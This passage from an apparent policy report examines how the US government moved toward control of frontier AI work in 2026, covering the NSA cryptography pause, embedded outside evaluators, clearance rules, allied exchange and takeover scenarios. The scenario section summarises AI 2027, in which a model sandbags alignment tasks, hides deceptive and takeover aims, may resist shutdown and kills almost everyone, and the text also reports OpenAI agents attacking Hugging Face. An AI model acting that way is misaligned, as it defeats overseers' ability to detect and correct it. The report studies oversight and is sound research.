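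Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department has authority over export controls of the kind Anthropic faced, so Michael could not impose them alone. His threat is still believable because the June letter showed that the government could make a company withdraw a model within a day, before any judge had considered whether the order was legal.

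### The pause in cryptography research

The NSA's best-documented influence on what AI companies study was in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and passwords secret. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it and use it to break codes.

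*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said all three companies did pause. One said Anthropic had been on hold since October, and both said Google had nearly stopped its cryptography research in November. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause, but said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

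The NSA said in a statement that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). The agency did not quite deny that it asked for a pause in one field. It may think a pause that keeps discoveries from China ultimately speeds up American technology.

The NSA is also considering stricter rules that might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at important code-breaking results, and limit how commercial customers can use AI for cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government normally demands clearances for work it commissions and has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

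These rules would go further than ordinary secrecy law, which normally covers a company's own research only if the government has contracted for it. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers already risk losing access to their own work. The "born secret" rule for nuclear data created a similar problem after 1946.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and a special case in which the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Soghoian thinks the government's effort to control access will fail because foreign AI companies can do the same research.

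How much harm the pause did depends on the size of the American lead. One source said that it had set Anthropic back nearly two months in cryptography, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and the lead in cryptography matches the general lead, the pause used up about two-thirds of it. However, the companies' other research continued, and if the pause prevented a theft, it may have preserved more of the lead than it used up.

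### The models that never appeared

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. VandeHei writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" but doesn't identify the models or their developers, give dates, or specify which powers officials used.

The sentence could describe different things. It might include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were publicly withdrawn in June. It refers to the administration as a whole, so another department may have made some of the decisions. A developer might also have withdrawn a model without being ordered to, after officials described a danger it had missed. But if officials rejected several models that companies wanted to release, the government has been using something very close to the licensing power it declined to create in the June order.

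### Whether fear of attack explains these steps

| Step | What it compelled | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Removal of Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for it | Anthropic's limits on military use |
| Executive Order 14409 | No action by developers, but they cannot refuse designation | What models can do in cyberattacks, with some mention of theft |
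| June export controls | A licence for any foreign national's access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | What the models could do without their safeguards |
| August framework | Officially nothing | What models can do |
| Super Intelligence Force | Nothing by itself | Unclear |
| Michael's threat | Nothing so far | Companies that might not cooperate |
| Cryptography pause | Nothing under any known legal order | What models can do, and theft by China |

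Officials mostly worried about what someone could do with a model, and in the Pentagon's case about what its developer would not let the armed forces do with it. Theft was their second concern. The June order includes a promise to protect American ideas from theft by adversaries, and fear of Chinese theft seems to have helped bring about the cryptography pause. Sabotage of AI projects does not appear among these reasons.

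The pause fits well with one part of the theory of takeovers, the prediction by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that guarding techniques and know-how would require much broader restrictions on people than guarding weights. In cryptography, the valuable secret is a mathematical idea that a researcher could explain in a conversation, and the NSA responded by considering security clearances. This is reasonable evidence that fear of theft can lead an intelligence agency to seek control over who sees AI research. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, because a clearance rule does little to protect a building or its power supply.

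The government's clearest response to threats against AI infrastructure was National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump signed on June 5. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The arrangement resembles the one Davidson and Hadshar suggested, in which the state protects several private projects without merging them. Officials also wanted to use private AI, and the memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

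The NSA said in December that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people". This could include preparations for sabotage, since a saboteur needs much the same access as a thief. Even so, the agency described its response as collaboration that would let companies develop their technology "at full speed".

In the published accounts of these American measures, officials do not cite an attack on a data center, in the Gulf or elsewhere, as a reason for taking control. Someone may still have attacked or threatened such sites in 2025 and 2026, and other governments may have responded differently. Supporting the claim that attacks cause takeovers would require a case in which a government took charge of a developer's work because of an attack. A strike on a commercial cloud site in another country would be a weak test, because the developer could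 move its work elsewhere and its own government might treat the strike as a military matter. An attack that ruined a leading model's training run in the United States would be a much better test.

The stated reasons may also be incomplete. The benchmark is classified, the framework is unpublished, and intelligence agencies that had discovered a rival's plans for sabotage would not want the rival to know. But the people who leaked details of the cryptography pause also discussed other sensitive matters, including fears about China, and the published stories describe theft rather than sabotage. A hidden fear of sabotage is therefore somewhat less likely to be the main cause.

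### How much control the government has

Most of the American system is still at the lowest degree of state control, which consists of advice and voluntary testing. Developers choose what to train, own the results and sell them to the public. If companies must restrict their own staff's access during a review, the August framework may add some features of the second degree, in which the state imposes security rules.

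For eighteen days in June, the government reached the fourth degree on the scale, compulsion by law. It controlled who could use two of Anthropic's models, but not how Anthropic trained them. The Commerce Department gave the order, so this was not a military or intelligence takeover as defined here. The Pentagon designation does not fit the scale well, because the government gave up a product it could not get on its own terms.

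Agencies have come closest to a takeover in cryptography, a narrow field. Companies stopped a line of research at the NSA's request, and they consulted the government on what to tell the public. If the NSA also gets to see results first and decides who has the clearance to work on them, it will have a large say in all three decisions that define a takeover, though the rest of each company could carry on as before.

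A narrow takeover like this might spread, because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at cryptography too. An agency that wants to control code-breaking ability may eventually take an interest in how companies train their general models. But the takeover might also stay narrow. Governments have been concerned with cryptography for far longer than with AI, and the American government tried and failed to control advanced encryption in the 1990s.

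### Prudence or secret regulation

VandeHei, who revealed much of the NSA's role, approves of it, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". The NSA has tens of thousands of staff and contractors at its headquarters and some of the world's best code-breaking tools. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency able to test leading models thoroughly and handle a sudden encryption crisis. CAISI, the civilian alternative, also received the companies' warnings but has far less code-breaking experience.

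Secrecy also had a sensible purpose. Security researchers often keep a serious flaw private until people have had time to fix it, because publishing the details would help attackers first. On December 2, sooner than the companies had expected, the NSA publicly urged organisations to adopt newer encryption, and it then issued specific guidance. All three companies welcomed this. If the NSA had cared only about reading other people's messages, it might have said nothing.

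Others see officials building a licensing system that the public cannot inspect. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the August arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and feared it would be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter regulation, objected that rules meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know them. These critics disagree about how much to regulate AI, which makes their shared objection to secrecy more persuasive. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge, argued that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

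The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but breaks into foreign ones, and an early look at a new weakness would help with both. Officials might delay a warning to use the weakness first. The December warning counts in the agency's favour, but outsiders do not know when it first learned of the problem, because the companies agreed not to publish exact dates.

The year's court cases show why secret decisions are harder to challenge than public ones. Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's designations of the company because they were public. One judge found that the government had broken the law, while another court found that it had not. A developer whose model officials quietly reject could in principle sue, but it would have to reveal the rejection, risk its access to future reviews and perhaps argue over a benchmark it had never seen. A wrongful rejection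 could therefore stand for years without any judge hearing about it. So could a wrongful approval, if officials let a dangerous model through because the Pentagon wanted to use it.

The government could reduce these risks without revealing how any model works. It could publish how many models it had reviewed, delayed or rejected, name the legal power it used each time, and let developers appeal to security-cleared reviewers outside the NSA. The Drell panel examined far more sensitive secrets and still published most of its conclusions.

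## Case evidence: outside scrutiny, independent researchers and exchange between countries

Until the autumn of 2026, American AI companies allowed little outside scrutiny that a takeover could remove. Outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests come too late. The problem that led OpenAI's autonomous systems to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, that summer arose much earlier in development, so these tests could not have caught it. Some of the worst risks also depend on how a company monitors the models it uses internally, which a test of the final product cannot show.

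After details of the attack came out, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access. Companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so the government has both encouraged and restricted this kind of scrutiny.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic went first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six people with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication.

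Three weeks later METR published two documents based on extensive internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have learned that outside experts with access to the evidence doubted this part of it.

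They still could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep it from other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

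OpenAI's program, which it announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves four organisations with narrower tasks.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | A wide range of internal tools and data | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
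| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | As above, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

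OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the access given falls short of that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. Its staff, whom OpenAI approves, have six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that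 it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The restrictions on conversations matter because an engineer who wanted to warn an outsider about a deceptive model would have to do it with the company's knowledge. Still, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a fairly serious investigation, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell the public about the refusal.

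### Which arrangements could survive classification

All of these arrangements rest on private agreements. A company that dislikes a report can end the evaluator's access, but the evaluator can then complain publicly, and the company may lose customers or face questions from legislators. In a classified program, an official would decide what to redact, and an evaluator who ignored the decision could go to prison. The agency that sponsored the evaluators' security clearances could also suspend those clearances, and under the *Egan* ruling courts would not ordinarily review its reasons.

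METR's work at Anthropic would be the hardest to preserve, because its value comes from letting the same few people look across the whole company, which compartmentalization prevents. The project's leaders would have to admit the team to every compartment that dealt with training, testing and internal use. They could do this, since inspectors general and a few senior officials have very wide access in other secret programs, but security officers would see each extra person as another possible leak.

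Goodfire's arrangement would be the easiest to keep, because its main audience is already inside the company. With clearances, Goodfire's researchers could do much the same work as contractors. But this arrangement also gives the public the least. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Under a more promising part of the terms, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access to the same committee. In a state project, the evaluators could send a full classified report to a congressional committee and publish a redacted version. The public would then depend on legislators to act on the full report, but the project's managers would no longer be the only people who had it.

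The most important term to keep is the evaluators' right to reveal that redactions affected a conclusion. A sentence such as "we could not publish the evidence that worried us most" would help a rival very little, but it would help legislators see where to investigate. The government would have to agree to this term before the evaluators began work, because officials could otherwise classify any disagreement, or even the fact that an assessment had taken place.

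Slow clearances could defeat all of this. Investigating an applicant for a clearance can take longer than the four months Apollo has for its entire assessment. If the government took over a project in an emergency, evaluators without clearances might have to leave on the first day and return only after the most important decisions had been made. Clearing a few dozen evaluators in advance would be a small burden compared with losing their scrutiny during those decisions.

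The civilian testing body, CAISI, already works partly in secret. In May, NIST, the standards agency that houses it, announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments (NIST, 2026). Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across the government may take part in the tests. If the government took over a project, it would already have a way for its experts outside the project to examine the models, but keeping people from outside the government involved would be harder.

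### Whether CAISI has stopped publishing

In June 2026, soon after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wanted CAISI to resume publishing and wrote to two White House officials about the reports (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). On November 8, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the centre as having "stopped publishing its research".

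That description is too strong. NIST's list of the centre's news and publications includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the order: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The centre has also published guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. On November 24, under its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A partner, Scale AI, published a chemistry benchmark in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

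However, the list contains no assessment of an American model since the order. The June directive may not be the cause, because the centre's published assessments had already been concentrating on Chinese models. The last prominent reports on American models date from late 2024, when the centre's predecessor and a British institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. CAISI still tests American models, but the public gets the government's findings about Chinese models and not about the ones most Americans use, and could easily miss a pause that didn't change this pattern.

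The centre's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader who might resist.

The order's vetting system allows even less outside scrutiny. Budd observes that the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the most consequential judgments now belong to an intelligence agency whose culture of secrecy makes its decisions hard to contest. Published accounts of the order mention no duty to report the results to Congress or the public. Older law requires the executive branch to keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence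 activities, but officials could argue that testing an American company's product is not an intelligence activity. The Justice Department used a similar argument to withhold the 2019 complaint about Ukraine.

Freedom-of-information law has so far not made key documents about the voluntary AI testing framework public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government has kept the framework from the public without classifying it.

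### Academic cryptography and the NSA

Academic cryptography is the best precedent for independent research on a subject that an intelligence agency wants to control. Until the 1970s the NSA had little competition in the field in the United States. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), which showed how two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the professional society organising a conference that some papers might break arms export law. Hellman, a Stanford professor, presented two students' work himself because the university's lawyer thought he would be easier to defend in court.

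In 1978 the government used a stronger power, its authority under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to order patent applicants to keep an invention secret. Disobeying an order carries up to two years in prison. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device. A group of inventors in Seattle received one covering a cheap voice scrambler they had designed with their own money. Both Davida and the group complained publicly, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

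Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then looked for an arrangement that academics would accept. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could suggest changes or ask an author not to publish, but the author could refuse. Davida belonged to the group and dissented, arguing that even voluntary review would harm research.

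The system was mild compared with classification, and many researchers ignored it. It constrained people more when their employers had reasons to please the government. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on new encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who worked for Xerox. Xerox decided not to publish it, but John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it online. AI researchers are in a similar position today, since most of the best-equipped ones work for companies that need government goodwill.

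The NSA sometimes helped academics too. In 1987 the army obtained a secrecy order on a method that three Israeli scientists had invented and already presented abroad, and the NSA reportedly helped get the order lifted. Susan Landau describes the case in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988).

Open research on cryptography grew after 1981 and produced annual conferences, commercial products and eventually many of the government's own standards. In 2000 the United States chose a Belgian design for its main encryption standard after a public competition in which researchers around the world tried to break the entries.

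The Clipper chip shows what outside scrutiny could add to review by people with clearances. In 1993 the US government proposed this chip for encrypting telephone calls. It used a secret NSA algorithm and let officials with legal permission recover the key. To reassure the public, the government invited five outside experts to examine the algorithm in secret, and they reported that it was sound. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, then published *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), which described a way to use the system while defeating the government's access. He found the weakness in another part of the system by experimenting with a prototype card that used the same technology.

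The five experts seem to have been right about the algorithm, which nobody had broken by the time the government declassified it in 1998, but their first report did not cover the part that failed. An AI evaluator with full access to one set of tests could likewise report accurately on them and still miss a danger elsewhere in the project, and OpenAI's assessors have similarly narrow tasks.

Open scrutiny could be slow even when it worked. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in a federal standard for generating random numbers might be able to predict the numbers. The NSA had helped write that standard. NIST withdrew it only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion of a deliberate back door.

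Independent AI researchers would have a harder time than the cryptographers did. A mathematician could invent or break a cipher with a modest computer and no help from the NSA, but someone studying deception in a frontier model needs access to that model. A government that took over the leading projects could therefore end much of this research by refusing access, without ordering anyone not to publish. Researchers could still use models with public weights, which were some months behind the best American ones in late 2026. With these, they might find problems common to many models but miss those that first appear at the frontier. The NSA's requests to AI companies in 2026 also went further than the 1981 system, because they concerned which research to do as well as what to publish.

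### Who could not get a clearance

Restricting clearances to American citizens would exclude a large part of the field. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers leading AI researchers, identified from papers accepted by a major conference in 2022. Of those in the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States and the remaining quarter in other countries.

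These figures show where the researchers studied, not their citizenship, and some who studied abroad have since become Americans. If half of the 63 percent with foreign first degrees were citizens, about 31 percent of the researchers would still be ineligible for clearances. Naturalised citizens can hold clearances, but investigators may take longer to check their relatives and contacts abroad. Noncitizens with rare skills can sometimes get limited access to classified work, but only up to the Secret level, and the most sensitive AI work would probably be Top Secret.

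Some teams may depend even more on immigrants. All eleven researchers Meta named to its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to The New York Times. A project that had to replace such people quickly might lose some of the people who best understood how its models behaved. There are fewer safety researchers than AI researchers overall, so losing a few specialists could leave nobody to run a particular kind of test.

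The government tried something like this rule in June, when its export controls barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using two of the company's models. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". A takeover with strict citizenship rules could disrupt a project's work for much longer.

The citizenship rules have a real security justification, because China's government can pressure researchers through relatives who live there, and a saboteur with legitimate access is among the hardest attackers to stop. But citizenship is a crude test. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the most valuable secrets of the Manhattan Project, was a naturalised British citizen whom British officials had cleared. Two-person rules and close monitoring would apply to every employee without excluding anyone in advance.

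Foreign evaluators would face the same barrier. Apollo Research began in London, and an American program could not easily admit staff who held only British citizenship. The American and British governments can recognise each other's clearances under existing agreements, as they did for British physicists at Los Alamos, but the evaluators' access would then depend on both governments.

### Exchange among allies

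Ten governments' AI institutes and offices formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members later dropped "safety" from the name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes also dropped the word from their own names in 2025.

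The network continues to do technical work and, according to NIST, has published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI. It has no power to inspect a company or demand a model, so its members depend on what developers and other governments choose to share.

Britain and the United States work together much more closely. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of the model's hacking abilities by the two countries' institutes in July 2026. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, so an early assessment could warn defenders before everyone could download it. The joint test came after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, which suggests that the restrictions did not stop technical exchange between close allies.

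Governments can also share secret information with each other. In December 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI had found in widely used cryptography were new and valid. American officials had briefed the agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British experts gave a second opinion without publishing the method. But Britain has shared codebreaking secrets with the United States since the Second World War. A country without that relationship might use the same vulnerable systems, but it would have had to trust the two governments' word.

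Classified exchange of this kind would probably survive a takeover, and an intelligence agency might find it easier than a company would. The larger network would be more fragile, because Kenya, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office have no comparable agreements with the NSA, and officials might not show them the results of testing a secret American model. Allies left out would have to judge the American project's risks without those results, and some might assume the worst.

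### Contacts with China and limits on travel

China does not belong to the network. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was useful but did not create a way to exchange information about dangerous models.

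Scientists have talked more freely. Since 2023, leading Chinese and Western researchers have met privately at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on some dangerous behaviours that no AI should show. In early 2025, several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country's safety work abroad. Such contacts let researchers learn which of their counterparts to trust, though they do not bind governments.

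China has also reportedly made exchange between countries harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. Those who did travel were told to report their plans in advance and describe their meetings afterwards. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to its parent company and could not travel freely.

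These reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and China has not published a general ban. If the reports are accurate, they support part of the theory that threats lead to state control. Chinese officials appear to have restricted AI researchers because they feared theft and detention, but they did not have to take over the companies to do it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the officials acted out of fear of sabotage.

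For now, access to each other's models partly makes up for the lack of contact between people. Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, American officials could study the model in detail without an invitation to a Chinese laboratory or a treaty on inspections. If China moved its best developers into a classified program, the weights would probably stop appearing, and the American government and independent researchers would lose one of their best sources of information about Chinese AI. An American takeover could have a similar effect on China, which can currently test the models American companies sell to the public.

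### How nuclear rivals shared safety technology

Rivals sometimes help each other avoid accidents despite secrecy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied several attempts to do this with nuclear weapons in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). A government may want its rival's weapons to be safe because an accidental or unauthorised launch could start a war. But explaining a safety device may reveal something about the weapon, or help the rival keep more weapons ready to fire.

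Ding argues that the difficulty of sharing safety technology with a rival depends largely on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple safety idea by describing it in general terms, and the rival's engineers can work out the rest. Complex systems require tacit knowledge, practical skill that people acquire by working together and cannot fully write down. Sharing them takes lasting contact between experts who trust each other, as well as permission from political leaders.

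In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official described the basic idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider adopting them. The speech did not reveal how the American locks worked, and Soviet engineers developed their own.

Closer cooperation took much longer. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites to compare ways of measuring underground explosions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of them built on those contacts, and in 1992 the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits. A 1994 agreement let the experts share unclassified technical information about the safety and security of warheads. By then Russia was poor, its nuclear materials were badly guarded and American leaders feared theft more than a Russian attack, so both governments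 had unusually strong reasons to cooperate.

By contrast, when China showed interest in American technology for locking nuclear weapons in the 1990s, the Clinton administration declined to share it, fearing that the details would reveal too much about American weapons. The two countries' weapons scientists had started to meet, but they had fewer shared projects and less trust to build on. Allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage ended most of these contacts in 1999.

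A classified AI project could follow the example of the 1962 speech with little risk by publishing the outline of a method for testing whether a model hides its abilities, or of a rule that two people must approve any change to the model's permissions. A rival could adopt either one without seeing the project's models. Methods for training a model to be trustworthy would be much harder to share. They may depend on know-how that researchers pick up only by working with frontier models, and they may also make a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. To cooperate on those methods, the two countries would need scientists who already knew each other, and would have to let them travel and talk.

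## Scenarios and expert interviews: designs for a careful state project

No government has run a frontier AI project under military or intelligence control, so anyone designing a careful one has to imagine how it might go wrong. Written scenarios and exercises can reveal sequences of events that planners had not considered, and interviews can gather experts' judgment. Neither can establish how often a takeover would happen or how often it would end well. A detailed scenario is also less likely than it feels. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening.

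### From theft to government oversight

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away many drafts. They are much less sure of the story after 2026, and think AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than they describe. They compare their work to the American military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan, which can raise important questions even if the conflict never happens.

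In the story, the government gains control of OpenBrain gradually and for several reasons.

| Date in the story | What prompts the government | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain's usefulness for cyber operations, data analysis and research | A Defense Department contract |
| February 2027 | China's theft of the weights of a model called Agent-2 | Military and intelligence staff on the company's security team |
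| May 2027 | Fear that employees will pass on research secrets | Security clearances for everyone who works on the models |
| August 2027 | Fear of losing the race to China | Wiretaps on employees and tighter limits on internet connections |
| October 2027 | A leak about a misaligned model, the company's growing power, and job losses | Seats on a joint Oversight Committee |
| November 2027, in one ending | A shrinking lead over China | Most of the computing power of five rival companies, for OpenBrain's use |

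In this story, theft brings the intelligence agencies into the company, and fear of more theft leads to security clearances. The threat of sabotage affects how a state project defends itself but does not cause the government to create one. After the theft, the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because China has already put 40 percent of its AI computing power in a guarded zone with no outside connections. China began to centralize its AI research in mid-2026, months before those attacks, because it was falling behind.

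In January 2027 only about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know what the models can do. Ten of the staff work on alignment, and five of the officials come from the government's AI safety institute. The clearance rules then push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, because managers fear they will talk to the press, but a spy stays. Los Alamos had made much the same mistake when it suspected Joseph Rotblat, who left the project on moral grounds, and trusted Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. Britain's AI institute learns nothing, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only released models.

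In September, signs emerge that Agent-4, a model better than any human at AI research, is working against OpenBrain. Agent-3, an older model used to monitor it, finds that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and AI takeover when its work does not call for them. OpenBrain's alignment researchers write a memo about these findings, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. The public learns of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times.

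The White House responds by creating the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and officials. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain rapidly vets several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the model down.

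The same committee produces both endings, so the story is not evidence that state control makes development more or less careful. But the good outcome depends on a leak to the press and the sudden admission of outsiders. A well-guarded classified program would try to prevent such a leak and would struggle to bring in outsiders quickly.

The slowdown also depends on luck. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind, and allows that Agent-4 might resist a shutdown. The real government has also been less friendly to developers than the fictional one. In 2026 the Pentagon removed a leading company's models from its systems, whereas in the story it draws the leading company closer.

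### What players did in crisis exercises

An advantage of exercises over written stories is that different people can face the same crisis and make different choices. The game Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Companies often emphasized safety to governments but neglected it internally. The game's designers based these findings on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years.

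This gives modest support to the assumption behind MAIM, that a state losing the race might attack. But a player who orders a missile strike risks nothing, and may be more willing to order one than a president would be. The finding also covers only the attacker, so it doesn't show whether the leading state's government would respond by taking over its own companies.

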